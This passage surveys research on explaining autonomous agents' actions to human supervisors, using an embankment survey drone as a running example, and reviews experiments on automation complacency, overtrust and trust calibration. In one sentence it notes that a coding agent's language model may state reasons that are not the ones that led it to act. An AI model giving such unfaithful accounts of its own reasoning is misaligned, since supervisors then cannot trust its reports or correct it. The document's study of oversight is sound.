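A foil also shows only what the supervisor expected, not why she expected it. If she asks why the drone came home instead of flying the eighth strip, she may think there is no wind warning, or she may not know that wind warnings matter. The best answer is different in each case.

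### A dialogue that compares two accounts

Dennis and Oren let both the supervisor and the agent give reasons. Each starts with a complete account of the run, including what the agent perceived and believed, which plans it had and which it selected. They then reveal parts of their accounts to each other until they find a difference that explains why they disagree about the action.

The agents in the dialogue are written in a simple programming language. Each plan has a condition, a priority and at most one action, and may add or remove beliefs. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, selects the applicable plan with the highest priority and carries it out. If two plans tie, it picks one at random.

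The dialogue opens with a question about why the agent did or did not do something at a given time. After that, the rules limit what each participant can reply:

| Move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Why did action A not happen? | It did happen, or: why do you think it should have? |
| Why did (or should) action A happen? | It did not happen, or: plan P was selected |
| Plan P was selected | I agree; I know of no such plan; a different plan was selected; the other plan has equal or higher priority; or: why was P selected? |
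| Why was plan P selected? | The beliefs in its condition held during a stated period |
| Belief B held during this period | I agree; it did not hold for all of it; or: why did it hold? |
| Why did belief B hold, or stop holding? | The agent perceived this, or an earlier plan changed the belief |

Dennis and Oren illustrate the rules with a rover that stops at a waypoint instead of going on to collect a sample. The person asks why it did not move on. Both agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving to the final location. But the person thinks the ground was still safe, which the rover had stopped believing at time 15. When the person asks why, the rover replies that it perceived the change, and the dialogue ends.

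In another example, a robot inspects barrels at a site such as a nuclear waste store when the person expected it to inspect a wall. The person and the robot have the same beliefs, but the person thinks walls take priority, while the robot's program gives both tasks equal priority. The program can detect this difference because the person has revealed the assumption, but the dialogue does not include telling the person about it.

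Dennis and Oren prove that a participant can always reply to an open move, and that every dialogue ends, because each reply either closes a question or leads eventually to an earlier time, and the run has a beginning. They also prove that the number of moves is at most proportional to g × T × k, where g is the number of beliefs in a plan's condition, T the number of time points and k the number of plans. Most importantly, they prove that if the participants disagree about what the agent did at some moment, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan that one of them lacks, a difference in priorities or something that the agent perceived.

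The last result guarantees that some series of questions will lead to the cause, but others may not. Dennis and Oren therefore propose asking "why?" about every point of disagreement and never accepting one. Even so, a single dialogue may reveal only one of several differences. To find the others, the participants would have to update their accounts and start again.

The proofs also assume that each participant has a complete account of the run, forgets nothing and works out the consequences of every plan correctly, which is not true of most supervisors. In the published examples, a second program took the person's role. Dennis and Oren admit that many of the dialogues they generated contained digressions that a person would find redundant, and that they selected examples that made intuitive sense. They leave testing the method with people to later work.

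### The drone's return as a dialogue

The embankment drone illustrates what its supervisor could and could not learn from such a dialogue. Its sound program, written in this simple language, has three plans. Two are for returning early, each for a different reason, and the third, which has lower priority, is for flying the next strip.

The supervisor first asks why the drone did not fly strip eight. The drone's program asks why it should have, and she cites the plan for flying the next strip. The rest of the dialogue depends on what has gone wrong.

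In case A, the drone replies that it selected the plan for wind warnings. The supervisor knows that plan but thinks no warning is in force, so she asks why the drone selected it. The drone replies that it believes there is a warning. She asks for the source, and it says it received the warning by radio after strip seven. The rules allow no further questions. She can now look up current warnings, find this one and see that her expectation was unjustified.

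In case B, where the sensor is stuck, the drone cites the battery plan instead. She asks why it was selected, and the drone reports two beliefs, that the battery is below half and that the charge will not last. She disputes both because she fitted a charged battery. When she asks for the source, the drone reports a sensor reading of 10 per cent. As in case A, the dialogue ends with something the drone perceived and she did not, but this time the drone is wrong.

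The rules cannot separate these cases, because an explanation goes no further back than the information the program received from outside. Dennis and Oren treat the agent's trace as correct. It is an accurate record of what the program received and did, but the information it received about the weather or the battery may be wrong, so the supervisor still has to check those herself.

In case B with the faulty rule, the sensor correctly reports 45 per cent. The drone cites a plan to fly home whenever the battery is below half. The supervisor's version of the plan also requires the charge to be too low for the rest of the journey, so the dialogue ends at a difference in rules. She is right again, but the dialogue would have ended the same way if the designers had intended the simpler rule and she had misread the manual, so finding out who is right requires checking the designers' specification.

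The accounts may also differ only in their preferences. Suppose the drone has another plan, to fly home when a more urgent job is waiting, and has just received such a job. The supervisor knows about the job and the plan, but she thinks a survey in progress takes priority. Whether the drone should have come home depends on what its owner wants, and the trace contains only the priority that somebody programmed.

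Each dialogue therefore gives the supervisor one specific thing to check, instead of leaving them to consider the weather, the battery and the software all at once.

### Changing the supervisor's model

*Plan explanations as model reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) approaches the same problem through automated planning, in which a program searches for the best sequence of actions. A planning model contains the starting facts, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of each action. The agent has one such model and the supervisor has another in her head, so a plan that is best under the agent's model can look wasteful or impossible under hers.

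On this view, an explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. If M_A is the agent's model, M_H is the person's and π is the agent's plan, the method looks for the smallest set of changes E, all taken from M_A, that makes π a best plan in M_H. Suppose the supervisor expects finishing the survey today to take one flight and coming back tomorrow to take two, so finishing today looks better to her. If she learns that a wind warning is in force and that the drone may not keep flying during a wind warning, going home becomes the best plan available. If she already knew the rule, the explanation would only need to include the warning.

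Model reconciliation covers more than a contrastive answer, because the plan has to beat every alternative, not just one foil. It can also be very brief, since it omits any difference that doesn't affect which plan is best. But the supervisor may have other mistaken ideas about the drone that don't matter today, and the smallest explanation will leave them uncorrected for the next flight.

The method needs an estimate of the person's model to start, whereas the dialogue uncovers her account through questions. A later version by Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) relies less on that estimate. According to Dennis and Oren, a program prepares a set of explanations and learns from data which one is likely to help when a user marks a step as inexplicable.

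A more serious difficulty is that model reconciliation assumes that the agent's model is correct. This works well in case A, where the supervisor lacks a true fact. With the stuck sensor, the drone's model contains a charge of 10 per cent, and the smallest change that makes its return look best is to add that figure to the supervisor's model. With the faulty rule, the smallest change is to persuade her that the drone must always return below half charge. The method would count both explanations as successes because she would now agree with the drone's plan, even though she would have given up a correct expectation.

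The calculation is still useful if she treats its result as a list of differences to investigate rather than a list of her mistakes. "The drone's plan makes sense if the charge is 10 per cent" is true in case B, and from it she knows to measure the charge. A fairer version of the method would allow changes to either model and require outside evidence before choosing between them. Finding the smallest change would then no longer be enough, because a single wrong sensor reading is a small difference whether she or the drone has it wrong.

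### Explaining before the supervisor is surprised

All these methods require someone to ask for an explanation. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, point out that many studies of explanation rely on an explicit request from the user. A supervisor with several drones in the air may not notice that one has turned round, or may notice too late to act.

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that agents working in teams with people should anticipate when their actions will surprise their teammates and explain those actions beforehand. They describe what should trigger these explanations, which they want to be brief, timely and suited to the situation. They aim to stop people from losing trust in an agent because they see a fault where there isn't one. The drone in case A could send "wind warning received, returning now" as it turns, so the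 supervisor wouldn't wonder about the battery.

Explaining in advance could do harm in case B. The message "Battery at 10 per cent, returning now" sounds equally sensible. Surprise would have prompted the supervisor to think about the battery she had just charged, and an early message might remove that surprise while the fault remains. An advance explanation is safer if it gives her something she can check, such as the battery reading and the time of the last full charge.

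A program that explains in advance also has to predict what will surprise people. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) first asked whether surprise indicates that people want an explanation. They gave 33 people from several academic institutions written scenes in which a kitchen robot does something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is standing by the table where the cups are, but it goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

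In the 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The probability rises by less than the odds, so someone with an even chance of wanting an explanation would have about a 77 per cent chance after a one-point rise. Each person answered for several scenes, so the 120 responses are not all independent. Everyone was also reading about a robot and looking at a still picture.

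Participants also rated six types of explanation for usefulness. Those that gave the key facts behind the action, such as the dishwasher being closed, averaged 4.4 out of 5. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the average to 4.1, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9. Naming only the action scored about 1.5, and naming only the overall goal scored about 1.6. These results fit Winikoff's filter, which keeps the facts that affected the choice and drops the rest.

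Wang and colleagues turned the findings into two algorithms and ran them in a simulated household. To decide when to explain, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user would expect after each action. If its next action is not on the list, it gives an explanation and adds the action, so that it won't explain the same sequence again. The explanation includes the conditions of the larger plans that the action belongs to, and the steps the robot will take up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. The kitchen robot explains that the cup is used, its hands are free and the dishwasher is closed, so it is going to the dishwasher to open the door.

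Wang and colleagues call their list a simple model of the user's expectations, and the embankment drone shows how it could fail. Every completed survey ends with a strip followed by the flight home. If the program treats all strips as the same action, this sequence is already on the list, and the drone will return after strip seven without explanation. Numbering the strips would fix this, but the list would still record the order of actions and not the reasons for them. Suppose the drone returns after strip seven because of a wind warning, explains why, and adds the sequence to the list. If a stuck sensor sends it home at the same point next week, it will give no explanation. A better trigger would also compare the drone's reasons with those the supervisor already knows, which would require a fuller model of her beliefs.

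### Agents without explicit goals

All these methods rely on goals, plans and beliefs that programmers labelled separately in the code. Many newer robots and software agents instead follow a learned policy, a trained rule for choosing an action in each situation. Like the language model in a coding agent, this policy has no separate list of beliefs and plans. Engineers can still log its inputs and actions, but the steps in between have no names that a user would recognise.

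If the embankment drone used a learned policy, its supervisor could still ask what it did and what its sensors showed, but not which plan it had selected. The dialogue would go straight from the flight home to a list of sensor readings, without showing which readings mattered. There would be no tree in which Winikoff's method could find the choice between going home and flying strip eight, and no stated goal, costs or conditions for model reconciliation to copy into the supervisor's model.

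Engineers can recover some of this by experiment. They can replay the flight in a simulator with a battery reading of 60 per cent and see whether the drone still turns back. If it carries on, the reading made a difference. They could repeat this with other readings to estimate the level at which the drone turns back. But they could not easily tell whether it learned a rule about batteries, learned to put a safe return before a finished survey, or picked up a habit from training flights in which low readings happened to come just before landing. These possibilities predict different behaviour on other flights, and a supervisor would want to correct them differently.

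They could also build a small goal tree that imitates the policy and take explanations from that. Such explanations would be readable, but they would describe the imitation rather than the policy. Where the two differ, an explanation would not be faithful, meaning that it would not report what produced the behaviour. A simple imitation is most likely to be wrong in the surprising cases.

A coding agent can give its reasons when its developer asks, but a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that led it to act. The agent's log is more reliable but covers less. It can show that the agent opened a certain file, ran the tests and saw two failures before changing the payment code. The developer can compare this with what she expected and may quickly find a difference, such as that the agent never opened the file containing the team's conventions. If the agent did open the file and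 broke the conventions anyway, the log doesn't record the belief or preference that led it to do so.

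## Experiments on how supervisors come to trust a system and check it less

A developer who has accepted fifty good fixes from a coding agent will probably read the next one less closely. Her trust may rest on what Lee and See call performance, process or purpose. Performance is what a machine has done, such as the fifty good fixes, and how reliably it did it. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is the use its designers intended.

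A supervisor who watches a system learns mainly about its performance. If she has seen a drone complete fifty surveys, she knows that it usually finishes, but many different rules would have produced the same flights. She needs a manual, some training or an explanation to learn how the system works and what it was designed to do.

Trust can also begin before a supervisor has seen a system perform. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which operators read what an automatic system was for before they used it. The operators began with something like faith in the system and only later judged how dependable and predictable it was. Lee and See add that trust is more fragile when it has a single basis, so a supervisor who knows only a machine's record may quickly lose confidence in it.

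### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how trust changes with experience. Operators had to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it, and could leave the equipment to automatic controllers or run it by hand. The researchers introduced faults, some brief and some continuous, and asked the operators to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with this plant.

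A fault affected trust for several trials. According to Lee and See, trust changed roughly exponentially, with the largest effect straight away and smaller ones afterwards. In an invented example, if a brief fault lowered an operator's trust by 40 points out of 100 and each good trial closed 30 per cent of the remaining gap, the gap after n good trials would be 40 × 0.7^n, which is 28 points after one trial and about 10 after four. In the experiments, trust did not recover fully even when the equipment did. One reason may be that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller was working. Under a continuous fault, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

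When one controller developed a fault, operators' trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. This makes sense because a supervisor can correct for a drone that always drifts two metres to the left, but not for one that drifts half a metre in a different direction each time.

The plant's operators generally used an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and switched to manual control when they trusted themselves more. A statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Habit probably explains some of that fit, since Lee and See report that trust and reliance were both slow to change.

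Two operators who trust a machine equally may therefore treat it differently, and either may be wrong about their own ability. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people were more confident in themselves than in an automatic aid, although the aid was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, when a car navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar city. The drivers who knew the city were also more confident of finding their own way.

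### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

A supervisor can leave a machine switched on and gradually stop checking it, which is less visible than choosing manual control. Muir and Moray found that operators who trusted their automation more monitored it less. This may be because trust leads people to look less often, or because people who look less often miss faults and so keep their trust.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. Each person simultaneously used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks to maintain set levels, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*,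 appears to describe the first of these experiments, with 24 participants.

Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The monitor usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it. When the monitor failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

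In one condition, the monitor's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 for the rest. In the other condition, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups were about equally good at spotting the monitor's failures in the first block, but from the second block on, the group with the varying monitor did significantly better. That group caught more than 80 per cent of the failures after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate remained low. Within the constant group, detection rates did not differ significantly between people with the more reliable monitor and people with the less reliable one.

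The researchers then switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did worse than the others. This suggests that working with a machine that performs consistently can leave people slow to adjust even to an obvious change.

In the 1993 paper's other experiment, participants' only task was to supervise the monitor. They caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the misses in the first experiment depended on both the automation's constant reliability and the competing work.

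Lee and See report that Parasuraman's group later found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and, in a separate study, with infrequent faults. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes another study, in which the researchers moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People still missed failures when the monitor's reliability was constant, so having the gauges off to one side does not explain the result. One effective remedy was to have participants take over a similar monitoring task for ten minutes. They were substantially better at detecting failures after they handed it back.

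Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the misses to complacency. The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But a missed failure does not show what the person assumed. A participant may have expected the monitor to fail but decided that the joystick task mattered more.

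In one study with a constant monitor, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring potential for complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. One would expect the opposite from the scale's name. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's actual performance. In Prinzel's experiment, self-confidence made complacency less likely but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload.

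### Relying on a system despite its record

The cockpit participants missed so many failures that they got little practice at noticing them. In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), people saw a robot go wrong and relied on it anyway. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It took an efficient route for half of them, but for the others it first went into the wrong room and circled there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

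All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it lose its way. Thirteen is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, even if about 21 per cent of people would refuse to follow, all 13 would still follow one time in twenty. Even so, seeing an obvious mistake did not make most people reject the robot's advice.

The researchers also ran small follow-up tests in which the robot behaved worse. In one, it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Of six participants, two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

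Lee and See's grounds for trust suggest one explanation. The robot had performed poorly, but its purpose appeared to be to guide people in an emergency. Participants may also have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still know the fire exits. Nothing they had seen the robot do supported the expectation that it knew them.

But the participants may not have trusted the robot at all. The researchers considered that some may have realised they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought following was part of the experiment. They also noted that the participants were young university students, who may trust technology more than other people. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of reliance than of trust, and it cannot establish how often people would follow such a robot in a real fire.

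Supervisors of software agents may also have to approve a persuasive plan before they have any performance to compare it with. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 people a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both. Taking part in the execution could help when the plan was good, but people easily misplaced their trust in a plan that looked plausible. Participants had less reason to check than they would with their own card, because nobody could lose money in the simulation.

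### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason to expect supervision to fail. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable or inefficient at it, but they leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. One of these is watching the machine for failures. A supervisor whose attention lapses will not notice the lapse, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

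Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than people can, or uses more information than they can, people cannot monitor each decision as it happens. They can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

The operator's remaining task is to take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge argued that people lose manual skills they don't use, and that they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. Automation takes away this practice, yet an operator probably needs more skill than usual in a breakdown. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

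The cockpit experiments support Bainbridge's broad prediction, since people supervising a steady monitor missed many of its failures. They support her account of vigilance less well, because participants who only had to watch the gauges did well throughout. An earlier experiment is even harder to reconcile with a half-hour limit on vigilance. According to Prinzel, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people perform a simulated air traffic control task for two hours with an aid that failed only twice. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, and Lee and See report that participants detected almost all the failures. The first failure may have put them back on guard, which would not happen to someone whose machine had not yet failed.

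The experiments therefore suggest that people can watch a machine for an hour or two when that is their only task, but do much worse when other work competes for their attention. This offers little reassurance in practice, because employers often automate a task so that the operator can do something else.

These experiments provide little evidence on the loss of skill. In a separate experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the three cockpit tasks by hand for ten minutes, leave one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then take it back. Participants repeated this cycle four times and showed no significant loss of performance when they resumed manual control. But ten minutes away from a task cannot reproduce the effect of months without practice, which was Bainbridge's concern.

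### When it is reasonable to check less

A supervisor who checks less has not necessarily made a mistake. Checking takes time that she could spend on something else, and most checks of a reliable machine find nothing. Let p be the probability that something has gone wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal it, L the loss that she would avoid by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average if

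p × d × L > c

Suppose the drone operator needs two minutes to look through a sample of photographs, and would need three hours to redo the survey if she missed a camera fault. Suppose the sample would almost certainly reveal the fault, so d is close to 1. Checking then saves more time than it takes if the camera fails on more than about one flight in ninety, because 2/180 = 1/90. If it fails on only one flight in 500, each check takes two minutes and saves about 22 seconds on average, so she would do better to skip it.

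Lee and See cite Moray's suggestion that reduced monitoring may be optimal in this sense. Participants in the cockpit experiments had reasons to neglect the gauges: the researchers had told them to focus elsewhere, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. To show that a participant was complacent, a researcher would need to compare how often the participant looked with how often they should have looked.

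*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this comparison for a multi-task flight simulation. In its model, the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which conflicts with the simple rule above that a lower failure rate justifies fewer checks. People using constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties than others for departing from that pattern, so they weren't monitoring optimally. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. These results depend on the penalties that the model's makers assigned to looking and to missing something.

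The argument for fewer checks can be wrong for several reasons. The most basic is that the supervisor may not know p. After 50 flawless flights, the failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent by the rule of three. At that rate, a two-minute check would save more than ten minutes on average. She would need about 270 flawless flights to lower that upper bound to one in ninety.

Checking also gives a supervisor the information she needs to decide how much to check. If she stops looking, she won't find out that a software update has made the camera worse. Her record of its performance will seem to improve because she no longer sees the failures. Occasional random checks can therefore be worthwhile even if they lose a little time on average.

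The calculation goes wrong in a different way if L is very large or falls on someone else. A blurred survey may waste an afternoon of the operator's time, but if she misses a crack in the embankment, a town could flood. Failures may also be most likely when she has the least attention to spare for checking. Strong wind, for example, makes a drone more likely to fail and may affect all the drones she is supervising at once. If she decided how often to check based on average flights, she would check too little in a storm.

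### What short experiments cannot show about rare failures

In the cockpit experiment, even the better constant monitor failed twice every ten minutes, and a participant could encounter 20 failures before the researchers switched the monitor off. A supervisor of a machine that fails once in 1,000 hours would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to encounter as many. Researchers cannot keep participants in a laboratory for that long, so they raise the failure rate.

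This changes what participants learn. A participant who has caught two failures knows that more may come and what they look like, whereas a driver or pilot may never have seen the machine fail and may not recognise the signs when it does. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation were 99 to 100 per cent reliable. This is plausible, but their own results are a reason for caution about extrapolating, because a monitor that caught 87.5 per cent of faults led to no more misses than one that caught 56.25 per cent.

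Experimenters can come closer to real conditions by letting the machine fail only once, late in the session. Each person then provides only one observation, because after the first failure they would expect another. If 24 people took part and half of them noticed the failure, the 95 per cent interval for the true detection rate would run from roughly 30 to 70 per cent. More participants would narrow the interval, but they would still be volunteers with an hour's experience of the machine.

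A supervisor at work may use the same system for years. She hears from colleagues that it never goes wrong, her employer may give her more machines to watch for that reason, and her manual skills may fade. Researchers also choose the faults in an experiment in advance and know the correct response. But a coding agent can misunderstand a request in a way nobody anticipated, and the developer may have to notice this without an out-of-range gauge reading to signal it.

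## Experiments on whether explanations correct expectations

A questionnaire about trust can show the same improvement whether an explanation corrected someone or misled them. For example, if the embankment drone turns back and its supervisor trusts it less, it might restore her trust by citing a genuine wind warning, which would correct her, or a false battery reading, which would mislead her.

### Raising trust and correcting it

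An explanation that raises trust corrects people's expectations only if the system deserves the added trust. An experiment therefore needs a system that is reliable at some times and unreliable at others, so that people can trust it too much as well as too little. It also has to measure people's decisions, because how much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it.

Even a count of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose a system gives right advice with probability r, and people accept right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. They decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so their share of correct decisions is

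r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Suppose an explanation only makes people more willing to agree, so that a and b both rise by 0.1. If the system is right five times out of six, the share of correct decisions rises by 0.1 × 5/6 − 0.1 × 1/6, or nearly 7 percentage points. People would score better without getting better at telling good advice from bad. An explanation improves their judgement of the system only if it widens the gap between a and b.

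### Explanations given in advance

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automatic aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify this.

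The explanation therefore raised the students' trust whether or not the aid was reliable, which corrected their expectations of reliable aids but worsened their expectations of unreliable ones. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, point out that the students received the explanation before they began and that it was not designed to help them judge when to trust the aid. They compare it to an excuse. Similarly, a drone operator who learns that cold weather can upset battery readings may forgive last week's early return, but she still won't know whether today's reading is wrong.

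Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, also gave their explanation in advance, and measured how much people left a robot unwatched. Their 60 participants played Snake, a video game in which the player steers a growing snake towards food without hitting the walls or its own body, while a small robot crossed a grid map about a metre wide on the table beside them. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one showing a comet. They could not pause the game, so anyone who watched the robot had to play more slowly or risk crashing. All participants were told which squares to report, and half were also told that the robot's programming was supposed to keep it off those squares.

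Each participant watched three trips of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot entered a forbidden square on two of the trips. Rosenthal and Carter compared how people played during the 20 seconds around each moment when the robot might make an error.

Over the whole experiment, the explanation had no significant effect on how people played or how much they said they trusted the robot. On the first two maps, people who had heard it pressed more keys and crashed less often than the others, which suggests that they were watching the robot less. The difference had disappeared by the last map. This change across the maps was statistically significant, but the differences on individual maps were not. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the change may reflect differences between the maps. For instance, the first had ten forbidden squares and the last had five.

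Rosenthal and Carter included errors and measured participants' behaviour, so they could have detected a correction, but they found none. The explanation described what the robot was supposed to do, and the robot failed to do it on two trips out of three. Anyone who watched the robot less because of the explanation therefore had an expectation that the robot's behaviour did not justify. The task was easy, and participants in both groups reported the errors quickly and accurately, so this did no harm.

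The explanation did give people a standard for judging the robot. Those who had heard it were more likely to say the robot was malfunctioning if it had entered a forbidden square than if it had completed an error-free trip. Ratings from people who had not heard it fell in between. Without the explanation, they could not be sure that entering the square was a fault.

### Explanations given with each recommendation

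Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations that changed with the situation. In their online experiment, participants completed three missions, searching eight buildings in a simulated town for intelligence in each. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and forced the team to restart the mission.

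Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera, which sometimes missed gunmen and so led the robot to call a dangerous building safe. In each group, some people heard only the robot's verdict, some also heard how confident it was, such as "78% confident", and others also heard what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people, with 18 to 31 in each of the six combinations.

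Participants did much better when the faulty robot explained its verdicts. Those who heard only the verdicts made the correct decision 72 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for those who also heard the robot's confidence and 87 per cent for those who heard its sensor readings. The verdict-only group completed 52 per cent of its missions, compared with 97 and 94 per cent for the other two groups. Average trust in the robot's ability was 4.3 out of 7 without an explanation and about 6.1 with either kind.

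Participants who received explanations thus trusted a faulty robot almost as much as others trusted a perfect one. Their decisions suggest that this was not overtrust, although the ratings alone make it look that way. Wang and colleagues also reported how often people followed the robot, which equals r × a + (1 − r) × b. Subtracting the share of correct decisions leaves (1 − r) × (2b − 1). The robot was wrong about one time in six, so r is about 5/6, and we can solve the equations for a and b.

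Without an explanation, people followed the robot 74.2 per cent of the time and were correct 71.9 per cent of the time, which implies that they accepted about 78 per cent of its right verdicts and 57 per cent of its wrong ones. When the robot gave confidence levels, they accepted about 96 per cent of its right verdicts and only 28 per cent of its wrong ones. These estimates are rough, because they use group averages and teams that had to restart a mission may have met a different proportion of errors. But the gap between the two rates widened from about 21 points to 68, far more than a general tendency to agree with the robot could explain. The higher trust may also have been reasonable, since a faulty robot is more useful if people can tell when to doubt it.

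This benefit depended on the kind of fault. Only the camera had failed, so the robot's other sensors could contradict it, and the conflict lowered the robot's stated confidence. A participant could also notice that the camera had detected no gunmen while the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation. The embankment drone has nothing to compare its battery sensor with, so it might report a wrong charge with complete confidence.

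People who heard only confidence levels also said they understood how the robot made its decisions, although a percentage does not reveal this. Wang and colleagues found this worrying. These participants could decide when to put on their gear, but they could not have worked out that the camera needed repair.

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference. Participants who heard its confidence followed it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for those who heard only its verdicts. This difference may be due to chance, but hearing that the robot was 78 per cent confident could also lead someone to reject good advice.

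### The US Army convoy experiments

In two US Army experiments with simulated convoys, supervisors had their own information to set against a system's reasons.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to guide a convoy of three vehicles through a town. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, a software agent recommended a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. Six of the agent's 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions were wrong. Participants could recognise these from map symbols and from their commander's messages, which might report that a hazard had cleared. They also had to watch camera pictures for threats and answer the commander's questions.

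In one experiment, Wright and colleagues divided 60 participants into three equal groups. The first group received only the recommendation. The second also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

On average, participants who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, those who saw reasons accepted 1.14, and those who also saw the age of the report accepted 2.65. Each group rejected about one in twelve of the right recommendations. The reasons therefore helped people spot bad advice without making them more suspicious of all advice. The table shows these results as rates, alongside the estimates for the faulty scouting robot.

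| Experiment | What people received | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, faulty robot (estimated) | Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| | Verdict and confidence | 96% | 28% |
| | Verdict and sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Wright and colleagues, less map information | Recommendation only | 93% | 54% |
| | Recommendation and reason | 91% | 19% |
| | Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 44% |

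This is probably because the reason gave participants something specific to check. Someone who reads that the agent recommends a detour because of a possible bomb can recall whether the commander has reported the area clear, while someone who reads only "change route" has to work out which of many messages might matter.

People who received reasons made the fewest mistakes but also gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, averaging 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The average was 62 for those who also saw the age of the report and 59 for those without reasons. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. The agent was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust was probably more accurate. Trust ratings would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between the three versions.

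It is less clear why showing the age of the report did so much harm. Wright and colleagues had included it to encourage people to assess the information actively. They predicted that it would overload people and so lead to more wrong acceptances, but the group that saw it did not report a higher overall workload, and it reported less time pressure and frustration than the group given only reasons. Wright and colleagues concluded that the extra information was ambiguous. Participants could see that a report was, for example, four hours old, but not whether that was too old, and they may have resolved the doubt by deferring to the agent. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure whether people found the information ambiguous.

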